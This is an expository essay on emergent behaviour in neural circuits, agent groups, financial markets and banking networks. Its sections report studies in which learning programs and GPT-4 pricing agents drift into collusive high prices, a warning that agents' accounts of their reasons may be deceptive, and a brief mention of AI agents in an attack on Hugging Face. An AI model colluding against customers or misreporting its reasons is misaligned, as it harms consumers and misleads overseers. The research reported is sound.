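About 20 per cent of the circuits produced the three bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then kept only those that matched real lobsters on 15 measures, such as the length of the cycle and the gaps between bursts. Each measure had to fall within the range they had found in 99 animals. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of the total. These included all 150 combinations of the model neurons, and six of the seven synapses could have any of the strengths tested. Only the synapse from LP to PY had to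 be weak, as it is in real animals. Two circuits could produce nearly the same rhythm even though the synapses and other properties that Prinz and colleagues compared all differed at least threefold.

Conversely, circuits with identical synapses produced very different rhythms because their neurons differed. A strong synapse can be harmless in one circuit and disrupt the rhythm in another, depending on the circuit's other properties, so listing acceptable values for each property separately would not identify the working circuits. A reductive model can easily handle this dependence, since the simulation derived the rhythm from the parts 20 million times. But, as with Schelling's maps, nobody could work backwards from the rhythm to the parts.

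Simulations show what could work, which is not necessarily what animals do. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models can settle how real circuits are built. But *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) reports that many of the important properties also vary two- to sixfold in experiments on real circuits. Crabs maintain the rhythm through large changes in temperature and acidity, but hidden differences between animals appear when conditions become extreme enough to make it collapse.

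That last finding matters to anyone who tests systems by their normal output, because two circuits can pass the same test and then fail under different kinds of stress. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* examines this in 100 models that have different parameters but produce similar output. The models tolerated changes to their synapses better than changes to the neurons themselves.

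### When the average neuron does not work

Researchers who find this much variation usually take an average, which can be badly misleading. Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002), in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, built 2,000 versions of a model neuron based on cells from the same stomach circuit. They randomly varied five conductances, which measure how readily particular kinds of ion flow through the cell's membrane. In 164 versions, the neuron fired in bursts of exactly one spike, or electrical pulse. They treated these versions as if they were recordings of one type of neuron from 164 animals, and averaged each conductance. A new model neuron built from those averages fired three spikes per burst instead of one.

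| Model neuron | Sodium conductance | Potassium conductance | Spikes per burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 400 | 20 | 1 |
| Second example | 50 | 20 | 1 |
| Third example | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| Average of all 164 | 283 | 38 | 3 |

To fire a second spike, a neuron needs enough sodium conductance to produce it and enough of this type of potassium conductance to reset the cell after the first. A neuron short of either fires only once. On a graph of the two conductances, the one-spike neurons therefore form an L, with one arm where sodium is low and another where potassium is low. Their average lies between the arms, where neurons have a fair amount of both. Of 500 further neurons with values near the average, only 28 per cent fired a single spike.

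Averaging sometimes works. When Golowasch and colleagues averaged neurons that all fired the same number of spikes, the result also fired that number, as long as it was two or more. Averaging can fail when parts achieve the same thing in different ways. Separate measurements of sodium and potassium would not have revealed this, because each set of values looked unremarkable on its own; both have to be measured in the same cell. The same caution presumably applies to people. A simulated "typical resident" built from the average answer to each survey question might behave unlike anyone who took the survey.

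### A chip that everyone understands

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) explored what would happen if neuroscientists had perfect data on every part of a system. They used the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers such as the Apple I. Engineers understand it completely, and enthusiasts had already reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and all their connections from photographs. Jonas and Kording used this reconstruction to simulate the chip booting three video games, and applied standard neuroscience methods to the simulation.

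One such method is to destroy a part and see what the system can no longer do. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time. Disabling any of 1,565 of them made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling some of the rest stopped only one game, because the transistors carry out small operations, such as adding two digits, and that game depended on an operation the others could do without. Someone who saw only these results might wrongly conclude that the chip has a Donkey Kong transistor. An algorithm for sorting neurons into types also found several "types" of transistor in the wiring, although the chip physically has only one.

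Jonas and Kording conclude that these methods find real structure in the data but miss how the chip processes information, and that more data would not fix this. They acknowledge that the experiment was somewhat unfair to neuroscience, because they used whole games, whereas a good experimenter would try to isolate a single operation. They add that isolating one function in a brain is often impossible.

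The chip also shows that being able to predict a system is different from understanding it. Because every transistor follows the same known rule, the wiring diagram was enough to simulate the chip perfectly and so predict what it would do next. To repair or redesign the chip, an engineer needs an explanation in terms of registers, adders and instructions, which was not visible in the list of transistors.

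### How simple units can store a memory

Neuroscience also has clear successes in deriving a system's behaviour from its parts. Hopfield's *Neural Networks and Physical Systems with Emergent Collective Computational Abilities* (1982) showed how a network of simple units can store a pattern and recover all of it from a large enough fragment. Hopfield shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for this work.

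In a common version of his network, each unit is either on (+1) or off (−1), like a spin in the Ising model. Every pair of units has a connection, whose strength is the number of stored patterns in which the two units are in the same state minus the number in which they differ. The network recalls a pattern by updating its units one at a time. Each unit multiplies the state of every other unit by the strength of their connection and adds up the results. It switches on if the total is positive and off if it is negative.

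Here are two patterns for a network of eight units, along with a copy of the first pattern in which unit 1 is wrong.

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pattern | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| Second pattern | + | + | − | − | + | + | − | − |
| Damaged copy of the first | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |

Unit 1 matches unit 2 in both patterns, so their connection has a strength of +2. It differs from units 7 and 8 in both, so each of those connections has a strength of −2. It matches units 3 to 6 in one pattern and differs in the other, so those connections are zero. In the damaged copy, unit 2 is on and contributes 2 × 1 = 2. Units 7 and 8 are off and contribute −2 × −1 = 2 each. The total is 6, so unit 1 switches on, which restores the pattern.

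The error does not spread in the meantime. If unit 2 updates before unit 1, it receives −2 from the faulty unit but +4 from units 7 and 8, so it stays on. Even without unit 8, the total for unit 1 would be 4 and it would still switch on. Hopfield likewise reported that failures of individual devices only weakly affected the collective properties.

No single unit or connection contains the first pattern. The +2 between units 1 and 2 reflects only that they agree in both patterns, and the same connections store both. An isolated unit has no memory, so the network's memory is emergent in the sense used here, but it is not mysterious. As in the magnet, every arrangement of the units has an energy, and each switch lowers it. Repairing unit 1 lowers the energy from −12 to −24. The energy cannot fall forever, so the network must settle, as the model city of Grauwin and colleagues did.

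However, the network can settle into the wrong pattern. Reversing every sign in the first pattern produces another that is just as stable, although nobody stored it. Storing too many patterns creates more false memories and eventually ruins recall. For random patterns in a large network, the limit is about 14 patterns for every 100 units. Real neurons are far more complicated than these units, so Hopfield's result shows how a nervous system could store memories collectively, but not how any particular animal does it.

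### Two fly models that made good predictions

The fruit fly has a much larger brain than the worm, but models based on its wiring have predicted a surprising amount. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated about 127,000 neurons, nearly the whole central brain. Every model neuron follows the same rule. It adds up the signals it receives, gradually loses what it has accumulated, and fires if the total crosses a threshold. The wiring diagram supplied the connections, an algorithm had already predicted which of them excite and which inhibit, and earlier research supplied the other values. Shiu and colleagues had to choose only one number, the strength of a single synapse.

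A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. When Shiu and colleagues switched on the sugar-sensing neurons in the model, the neurons that lift the proboscis fired. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths at random, those neurons fired in only one of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the fly's own wiring.

They then compared the model with living flies. They used light to activate 106 types of neuron one by one and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model had predicted movement for 11 types, and 10 of these did cause it. It had predicted no movement for the other 95, and was wrong about four. Researchers had thought that taste neurons called Ir94e neurons attracted flies to low levels of salt, but in the model these neurons suppressed feeding. They also suppressed feeding in real flies and, as the model had predicted, did not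 suppress the response to very strong sugar.

Across 164 predictions of all kinds, 91 per cent agreed with the experiments. That figure makes the model look a little better than it is, because most of the 106 types of neuron do not move the proboscis. Guessing "no movement" every time would have been right for about 87 per cent of them, compared with 95 per cent for the model, but would have missed all 14 types that do move it. The model found 10 of those. Leaving out this experiment, Shiu and colleagues give an accuracy of 84 per cent, which is probably the fairer number and still impressive for a model with one adjustable value.

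Direct connections alone would have been a poor guide to whether one neuron activates another. Two groups of touch-sensing neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, with 103 and 78 synapses respectively. The model predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly, as happened in the flies. In the model, the second group also excites three neurons that inhibit the grooming neuron, which could explain the difference, but nobody has yet confirmed this in a living fly.

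The model's neurons are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting a silent one has no effect. As a result, the model missed a neuron that probably works by releasing another from inhibition. It was also wrong about a neuron called Usnea, which appears to use neuropeptides. Shiu and colleagues cite Randi and colleagues on this point, and expect their model to do badly wherever signals outside the wiring matter.

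The worm and fly results therefore conflict less than they seem. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about a few well-studied reflexes, while Randi and colleagues compared the size of the response in every pair of neurons they could measure. The fly's brain may also be easier to divide into parts. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* uses another model to argue that the brain's activity splits among small groups of neurons that have little effect on one another, although only experiments on live flies can confirm this. When a system splits up like this, one can predict one part without modelling all the others correctly.

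Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, added information about what the circuit is for. They modelled 64 types of cell in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. The wiring fixed more than 1.5 million connections but left 734 unknown values for the properties of cells and synapses. They had no recordings of neural activity to work from, so they set these values by training the network to detect motion in video clips. They then checked the network's cells against 26 earlier studies of real flies.

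They trained 50 versions of the network and examined the ten that did best. Together, these ten correctly predicted whether a cell responds more to brightening or to darkening for all 32 cell types where experimenters knew the answer, and the best single version got 30 right. The ten versions also identified the cells known to detect motion, T4 and T5. The network needed both detailed wiring and training to make all these predictions. With the full wiring but random values for the unknowns, it still predicted responses to brightening and darkening, but not to motion. With training but only a coarse record of which cell types connect to which, it predicted neural activity poorly.

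The 50 versions did not all reach the same solution. In some, a cell that detects upward motion in real flies detected downward motion, and in others it did not detect motion at all. Prinz and colleagues also found many working circuits, but here there was a way to choose between them. Versions in which this cell behaved as it does in real flies were slightly better at the task on average, and knowing its real behaviour was enough to identify the versions that also had two of its neighbours right. A few measurements of the whole system can make up for a lot of missing information about its parts.

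### From neurons to agents

A group of people or AI agents can be compared to a brain, with the members as its neurons. Marvin Minsky made the reverse comparison in *The Society of Mind* (1986), describing a mind as a large collection of "agents", each too simple to have a mind of its own. In his best-known example, a child builds a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder only switches on other agents, which find a block, pick it up and put it down. None of them has a concept of a tower, but together they build one. Minsky distinguished Builder as an agent, which is little more than a switch, from Builder as an "agency", the whole system that seems to know how to build.

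Groups work like this in some respects. Like Hopfield's network, a group can hold knowledge that no single member has, because the knowledge is spread over the members' habits, files and contacts. Its members can specialise, and it can function even if nobody understands all of it. As with the chip, if a team fails when one member leaves, that does not show that the member was responsible for whatever failed. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) compares language-model agents in a group to the cells of an organism, which are also very complicated inside, and proposes studying the agents as interacting units without first explaining how each one works.

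Unlike a group of agents, an animal's neurons also evolved together, for the benefit of one body that they cannot leave. When Prinz and colleagues assembled circuits from plausible parts, only 2.2 per cent produced a realistic rhythm. Real animals nearly always produce one, and Prinz and colleagues suggest that some process adjusts neurons and synapses until the whole circuit performs properly. A newly assembled group of agents has no such history, so there is little reason to expect its members to fit together as neurons do unless someone provides a process that tunes the whole group.

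People also differ from neurons in that they have their own aims, which may conflict with the group's, and can quit. A neuron fires whenever it receives enough input, but even an AI agent can refuse what other agents ask. The agents that Najarro and colleagues consider keep a lasting memory, use shared tools, and can act without a prompt or decline to act when prompted.

The most useful difference may be that agents have language. Scientists can usually trace how a pattern arises in the Game of Life because each cell is simple. A language model is far more complex, but Najarro and colleagues argue that a group of them is still unusually open to study, because researchers can read the messages they exchange and ask them why they did something. Agents also leave traces that a worm does not, such as shared files and records of the tools they used. In TerraLingua, a simulated society of language-model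 agents with limited lifespans, an observer called the "AI Anthropologist" reconstructs the society's history from its logs and the things its members made.

*Conversable Complexity* makes an argument about method but reports no experiment on how well such questioning works. Najarro and colleagues warn that an agent's account of its reasons may be incomplete or deceptive, and that training models to report their reasoning more faithfully has not made these accounts reliable on their own. They recommend checking the answers against the agent's behaviour, the traces left in the environment, and the model's internal activity.

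Questioning the members of a system can reveal what they want and how they respond to each other, but even if they answer honestly, somebody still has to work out the combined effect of those responses. The residents in Schelling's segregation model, for example, could all have truthfully told an interviewer that they were happy with an even mix.

### Acting as a group and feeling as one

The comparison with brains also suggests that a group might have a mind. A group could have the ability to act without being conscious. A company, for example, can have aims, keep track of evidence and sign contracts. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups really are agents, partly because a group's judgements can differ from those of its members.

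Three engineers will each support closing a bridge only if a crack is growing and traffic exceeds the safe load. One believes both things, one believes only that the crack is growing, and one believes only that the load is too high. A majority accepts each reason, but only one engineer would close the bridge. If the panel votes on each reason separately and closes the bridge when both pass, it acts against the judgement of two of its three members. The panel need not feel anything for this to happen, but anyone dealing with it needs to know its procedure as well as its members' opinions.

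In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Ned Block imagined giving the people of China, then about a billion, two-way radios that connect them to each other and to an artificial body. Each person follows a few simple instructions to do the job of one small component, such as a neuron, and together they control the body as a brain would. Block was attacking functionalism, the view that having a mind depends only on how the parts affect each other, whatever they are made of. Functionalism implies that this system has a mind for as long as people keep following the instructions. Block thought it very doubtful that the system would feel pain or see colours as we do.

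Functionalists can reply that a lump of neurons looks equally unpromising, and that our intuitions about such a strange system are weak evidence. Neither side has a decisive argument. But the dispute doesn't affect whether the nation can act, since Block stipulates that the body behaves like a person's. His example also differs from an ordinary group because the participants act as neurons, putting aside their own aims and using their radios only to pass on signals they need not understand.

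The same distinction applies to claims that the AI agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, thought as a collective. Their messages and actions can show how much they coordinated, but not whether the group or any agent in it was conscious.

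## Markets: sound banks, trading programs and failures of the whole system

Banks and trading firms each serve their own owners, unlike an animal's neurons, which evolved to serve one body. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, regulators mostly checked these firms one at a time and paid little attention to systemic risk.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices, already down more than 4 per cent that day, fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then rebounded almost as fast. No economic news explained it. Staff of the two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reported their investigation in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited version of their summary, which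 follows the crash almost second by second.

At 2:32 p.m. in New York, the mutual-fund company Waddell & Reed began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Traders were already nervous about Greek government debt, and standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. The company's program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or speed. Tying sales to volume is supposed to keep a big seller from swamping a quiet market.

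The first buyers were probably intermediaries, including high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very rapidly and try never to own much. The high-frequency traders built up a combined holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. Arbitrageurs also bought E-minis while selling the matching shares, which moved the selling pressure into the stock market. E-minis and the main fund tracking the same index each fell by about 3 per cent in those four minutes.

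By then few buyers wanted to keep what they bought, and the fast traders began passing contracts among themselves. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, but their combined holding grew by only about 200. The selling program based its sales on total volume, so this trading led it to offer more contracts. For example, if traders pass the same 1,000 contracts around ten times, the recorded volume is 10,000, and a program with a 9 per cent target offers another 900, even though no new buyers have arrived.

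In those 15 seconds, the price dropped another 1.7 per cent, and standing offers to buy fell to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. Waddell & Reed's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then, and it sold the rest as the price rose, finishing at about 2:51.

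Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares use programs that pause when prices move too far, so that somebody can check whether the data are wrong or a catastrophe has happened. Many paused at about 2:45, and a significant number of firms then withdrew completely. Where no real buyers were left, sales went through at "stub quotes", absurd prices that dealers posted only because a rule required them always to quote one. Shares in the consultancy Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50 (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016, *The Flash Crash*). Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

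Each of these programs was following its own rules correctly.

| Program | Its rule | Its effect that afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| The fund's selling program | Sell 9 per cent of recent volume | Sold faster when fast traders raised the volume |
| High-frequency trading | Hold only a few thousand contracts | Resold into a falling market |
| Arbitrage | Buy the cheaper of two linked products and sell the other | Carried the fall from futures to shares |
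| Share dealing | Stop when prices move too far | Took away buyers when sellers most needed them |
| Stop-loss orders | Sell once a price falls to a set level | Added sellers as prices fell |

A dealer that stops trading during a panic is protecting itself, and one dealer stopping alone would barely affect the market. The trouble arose because many stopped at the same time.

The fast traders are an especially clear case because they behaved as usual during the crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash* (2017), examined every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, by more than 15,000 accounts. They used the first three days to identify 16 accounts as high-frequency traders, then examined how those accounts traded in the crash. The 16 together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the relationship between their holdings and prices did not change significantly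 while the market fell. Someone who had measured these traders on the first three days would therefore have correctly described their behaviour on the fourth, but could not have predicted the crash without also knowing that somebody was about to sell 75,000 contracts. The slower intermediaries, whom Kirilenko and colleagues call market makers, did behave differently in the crash.

The fast traders could still harm others while behaving as usual. On the three days before the crash, they accounted for about 34 per cent of all purchases that took up a seller's standing offer, but almost 58 per cent of the last such purchases before the price rose. Slower traders then had to pay more. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding to trade ahead of others.

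### The dispute over causes

The exchange and the seller both rejected the idea that one sale had set off the crash. CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the day's volume, and that the fund made less than 5 per cent of the sales in the steepest three and a half minutes. Waddell & Reed, the seller, said in a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* that the market normally absorbs trades of this size easily.

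Share of volume is a poor measure of the sale's effect, however, because fast traders bought back most of what they sold and the fund did not. Between 2:32 and 2:45, according to the summary in MarketWatch, investors reducing their positions sold about 80,000 contracts net, while those adding to theirs bought about 50,000. Without the fund's 35,000, the sellers would have wanted to sell slightly less than the buyers wanted to buy. This comparison is rough, since buyers might have bought less at higher prices, but it suggests the sale mattered a great deal, though it was not sufficient by itself. The same fund had earlier sold at least as much, using several methods that took account of price and time, and needed more than five hours for the first 75,000 contracts. The speed of the sale and the thin market on 6 May were probably as important as its size.

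Prosecutors later blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader in London who used a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel before anyone could accept them. He used this practice, called spoofing, to push prices down by giving a false impression of supply. On 6 May, his orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of the sell side of the E-mini order book, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). He admitted in a settlement to contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, as Bloomberg News' *Trader Blamed for 2010 Flash Crash Gets No Jail for Spoofing* (2020) reports.

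An admission in a settlement is weak evidence about what moved a market. Aldrich and colleagues studied the order book millisecond by millisecond and think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. His program kept its orders at least three or four price steps away from the best offer, and imbalances that far from the current price had almost no relation to later prices. The program's orders were also gone by 2:40, before the steepest fall. Aldrich and colleagues concede that other firms' programs might have withdrawn in response to such orders, but they cannot check this because the rules of those programs are not public.

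Another theory concerns the many separate venues on which the same American shares trade. Arbitrageurs normally keep prices on these venues together, so a seller on one can in effect reach buyers on all of them. Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019), present what they call suggestive evidence that this arbitrage broke down and left sellers with only the buyers on their own venue. INSEAD Knowledge reports that the stocks whose prices first diverged across venues were also the first to crash.

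Even the reason for the recovery is uncertain. CME Group credits the five-second pause, which gave buyers time to return. But Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in the main S&P 500 fund had been arriving later and later since the start of the crash. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label them as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they distrusted the data and returned when they could tell which reports were old. Aldrich and colleagues describe this part of their work as preliminary. The labels also appeared shortly after the pause, so their effects are hard to separate.

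All these explanations are reductive, and a more detailed model of the parts can reproduce a crash. In a simulation by Aldrich and colleagues, large sales can trigger a crash without any news, and the probability depends on the ratio of fast traders to long-term investors. Such a model can identify dangerous conditions, but it could not have predicted the date and time of the crash.

### Banks that are alike

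The E-mini market returned to near its earlier level within half an hour, but the losses in a banking crisis can last for years. In *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (Haldane and May, 2011), Haldane, then a senior official at the Bank of England, and May, an ecologist, studied why the banks had failed together. Before the crisis, banks had adopted elaborate financial products that seemed to offer each of them good returns at little risk, and hardly anyone had considered their effect on the whole system. Haldane and May compared the banks to species in a food web and to people who can infect each other. Their diagnosis, as summarized in Physics Today's *Biology provides insights into recent banking crisis*, was that the banks were too alike and too closely connected.

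Similarity between banks can be dangerous even if they have no dealings with each other. Suppose two assets will each lose some fraction of their value, and the losses are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A bank fails if it loses more than 0.8 of what it invested. If two banks hold different assets, each has a 20 per cent chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent.

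Now suppose that both banks split their money equally between the assets. A bank fails only if the two losses add up to more than 1.6. On a square showing every possible pair of losses, the pairs that cause failure form a triangle in one corner, with two sides of 0.4 and an area of 0.4 × 0.4 / 2 = 0.08. Each bank now fails with a probability of only 8 per cent. But because the banks hold the same assets, if one fails, so does the other, and the probability of a joint failure has doubled from 4 to 8 per cent.

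| What the banks hold | A given bank fails | Exactly one bank fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One asset each | 20% | 32% | 4% |
| Three-quarters in one asset and a quarter in the other, with opposite favourites | 10.7% | 10.7% | 5.3% |
| Half in each asset | 8% | 0% | 8% |

When one bank fails, the other can take over its customers, but when both fail nobody is left to lend. The equal split is worse for society than complete separation if a double failure costs more than eight times as much as a single one. If it costs ten times as much, the arrangement in the middle row has the lowest expected cost of the three.

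In *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011), Beale, Rand, May and colleagues studied this problem with more banks and assets. Each bank is safest when it spreads its money as widely as possible, but if every bank does this, they all hold the same mixture. When multiple failures are especially damaging, the system usually does better if banks diversify in different ways. A regulator who only tells each bank to reduce its own risk may therefore make the whole system more likely to collapse.

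### Banks that are linked

Banks also lend to each other, and these links can either absorb losses or spread them. In a system of ten banks, suppose each can lose 10 before it fails. If one bank loses more than that, it cannot repay the excess to the banks that lent to it. If it borrowed equally from the other nine, they share the remaining loss. If the banks form a ring, with each borrowing only from the next, a single bank takes all of the remaining loss, and if that bank fails, it passes on whatever it could not absorb. The banks could also form two separate groups of five, with links only inside each group.

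| Loss at the first bank | Failures if all ten are linked | Failures in a ring | Failures in two separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 150 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

With a loss of 65, the fully linked system does best, because the remaining 55 is only about 6 for each of the nine lenders. With a loss of 150, each lender has to bear more than 15, and all of them fail. The tipping point is at a loss of about 100. One bank fails at a loss of 99 and all ten fail at 101, which nobody would discover by observing the system under ordinary losses. With separate groups, only five banks fail after the loss of 150, but depositors and other outside lenders bear more of it.

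Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi proved a general version of this result in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015). In their model, dense connections make the system more stable when shocks are small, but less stable once shocks exceed a certain size. The same links can therefore protect banks in normal years and spread losses in a crisis. People who disagree about whether connected banks are safer may have different sizes of shock in mind.

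These models leave out a lot, including panic and the fall in asset prices when failing banks sell in a hurry. The physicist Neil Johnson objected to basing policy on models as simple as those of Haldane and May without rigorous statistical tests, and asked whether anyone would fly in a paper plane scaled up to the size of a 747. Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets* also quotes the economist Thomas Lux, who considered it essential to use existing knowledge of networks in studying banking risk.

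Testing is harder because outsiders usually cannot see how much each bank owes each other bank. *A dynamic approach merging network theory and credit risk techniques* therefore infers the network from each bank's total lending and borrowing, and reports that the results depend only weakly on which network one infers. When banks have too little capital or markets are extremely volatile, its model enters a regime of strong contagion, in which initial losses make further failures substantially more likely.

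### Pricing programs that learn not to compete

Unlike the trading programs in the Flash Crash, which together hurt many of their owners, pricing programs can collectively benefit their owners and harm customers. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated competing sellers that each used a simple learning program to set prices. The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate.

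Each program used a method called Q-learning. It kept a table with a score, Q, for every price it could charge after every possible combination of the previous round's prices. After each round it updated the score of the price it had just charged:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit this round + δ × best Q available next round).

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives future profit. The program usually chose the price with the highest score, but sometimes it picked one at random, and these random picks became rarer over time.

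Such a program would learn the most profitable reply to a rival whose price never changed. When two programs learned at the same time, they usually settled on prices well above the competitive level, and what they earned was typically 70 to 90 per cent of the way from competitive to monopoly profits. To find out what held prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and over the next few rounds both returned to roughly the old level. The first program usually lost more from the cut than it gained, so neither had a reason to undercut the other. The effect weakened with three or four sellers but did not vanish.

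The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. At one price change every five minutes, 500,000 rounds would take nearly five years, and no real market goes unchanged for that long. Critics also question whether the high prices amount to collusion. Abada and Lambin, in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, attribute such prices largely to programs that stop experimenting too early to discover that undercutting would pay. Customers pay the high price in either case, but the remedy may differ, because if Abada and Lambin are right, programs that experimented more would compete more.

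Language models weaken the objection about speed. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), had agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a similar simulated market. They first checked that the model could find the most profitable price when it was the only seller. Pairs of agents then reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, without instructions to collude. Small differences in the wording of the instructions affected prices considerably. Prices were higher when the instructions warned against undermining profitability than when they mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The agents' written plans often stated the aim of avoiding a price war.

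GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may price differently. The laboratory market was also far more orderly than most real ones. The sellers had similar costs and could see each other's prices, demand was stable, and no new competitor could enter. In a real market, firms might use different models with different instructions, and would probably find it harder to settle on a high price.

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which Assad, Clark and colleagues studied in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). Profit margins rose after stations apparently adopted pricing software, but only where they had competitors nearby. Where there were just two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted it. We would expect this pattern if the programs had learned to compete less. However, Assad and colleagues had to infer which stations used the software from sudden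 changes in their pricing, and could not see what the programs were doing. The case is also legally difficult, because competition law in the United States and Europe mainly prohibits agreements between firms, and there may be none here.

### Pausing markets and regulating the system

The most direct response to the Flash Crash was the circuit breaker, a rule that stops trading after a large price movement. A rule of this kind had already stopped trading in the E-mini during the crash. It triggers when a chain of stop orders would move the price by more than six index points. Traders can then enter, change or cancel orders for five seconds, but nothing trades until an auction sets a new starting price. The circuit breakers that covered the whole stock market did not trigger on 6 May because the fall was not large enough.

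In June 2010, the SEC approved a trial rule that paused trading in any S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price had changed by 10 per cent in the previous five minutes. Stock exchanges later replaced this with price bands that move with the market and block any trade outside them. Regulators also lowered the threshold for the first market-wide halt to a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500.

Bands and clearer rules for cancelling trades deal directly with the one-cent trades of 2010. Their wider effect is harder to judge, because nobody can observe what a market would have done without a halt. The market-wide breakers stopped trading on four days in March 2020, at the start of the Covid pandemic. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, but prices went on falling for other reasons. On 24 August 2015, the rules for individual securities caused nearly 1,300 pauses. Many were in funds that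 hold baskets of shares. Pauses in those funds and in the shares they held made it hard for traders to work out what the funds were worth.

Traders who expect a halt may also rush to sell before it starts, which pushes prices closer to the level that triggers it. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of January 2016, with a 15-minute pause after a fall of 5 per cent and a halt for the rest of the day after 7 per cent. It closed the market on 4 January and again on 7 January, when trading lasted less than half an hour. The authorities suspended the rule that evening. Chinese shares were already under pressure, so the rule was probably not the only cause of the falls, but the small gap between the two thresholds gave traders a strong reason to sell as soon as trading resumed.

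Circuit breakers have not ended flash crashes. Kirilenko and colleagues mention a similar episode in the US government bond market in October 2014, and there was another in the pound in October 2016. Madhavan, in *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* (2012), expected the reforms to help but thought another crash with a different trigger was still possible.

Regulators added rules for banks that depend on a firm's place in the system as well as its own soundness. The largest and most connected banks must now have extra capital, on the grounds that their failure would do more damage to others. Authorities can also require all banks to build up capital in good times. Many derivatives must go through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller so that one firm's failure does not immediately harm its trading partners. However, all the firms that trade through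 a clearing house then depend on it.

Banks withstood the shock of March 2020, but with enormous support from central banks and governments. In March 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged a rescue in which a rival bought Credit Suisse, one of the banks subject to the extra capital requirements. Stronger banks are probably less likely to start a chain of failures, but these episodes do not show how the system would cope without public help.

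Some authorities have started to test firms' reactions together. In November 2024, the Bank of England published the results of its system-wide exploratory scenario, which gave about 50 banks, insurers, funds and clearing houses the same hypothetical market shock and asked each how it would respond. The Bank then compared the answers and went back to the firms with the combined effects. Each plan was reasonable by itself, but the Bank had to compare them to discover that some funds planned to borrow from banks that did not intend to lend to them.

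### Official views on shared AI models

Financial authorities have begun to worry that AI could make firms more alike. If most lenders relied on the same model, each might judge borrowers better than before, but they would all be wrong about the same borrowers. They could then suffer losses at the same time, like the two banks that split their money equally.

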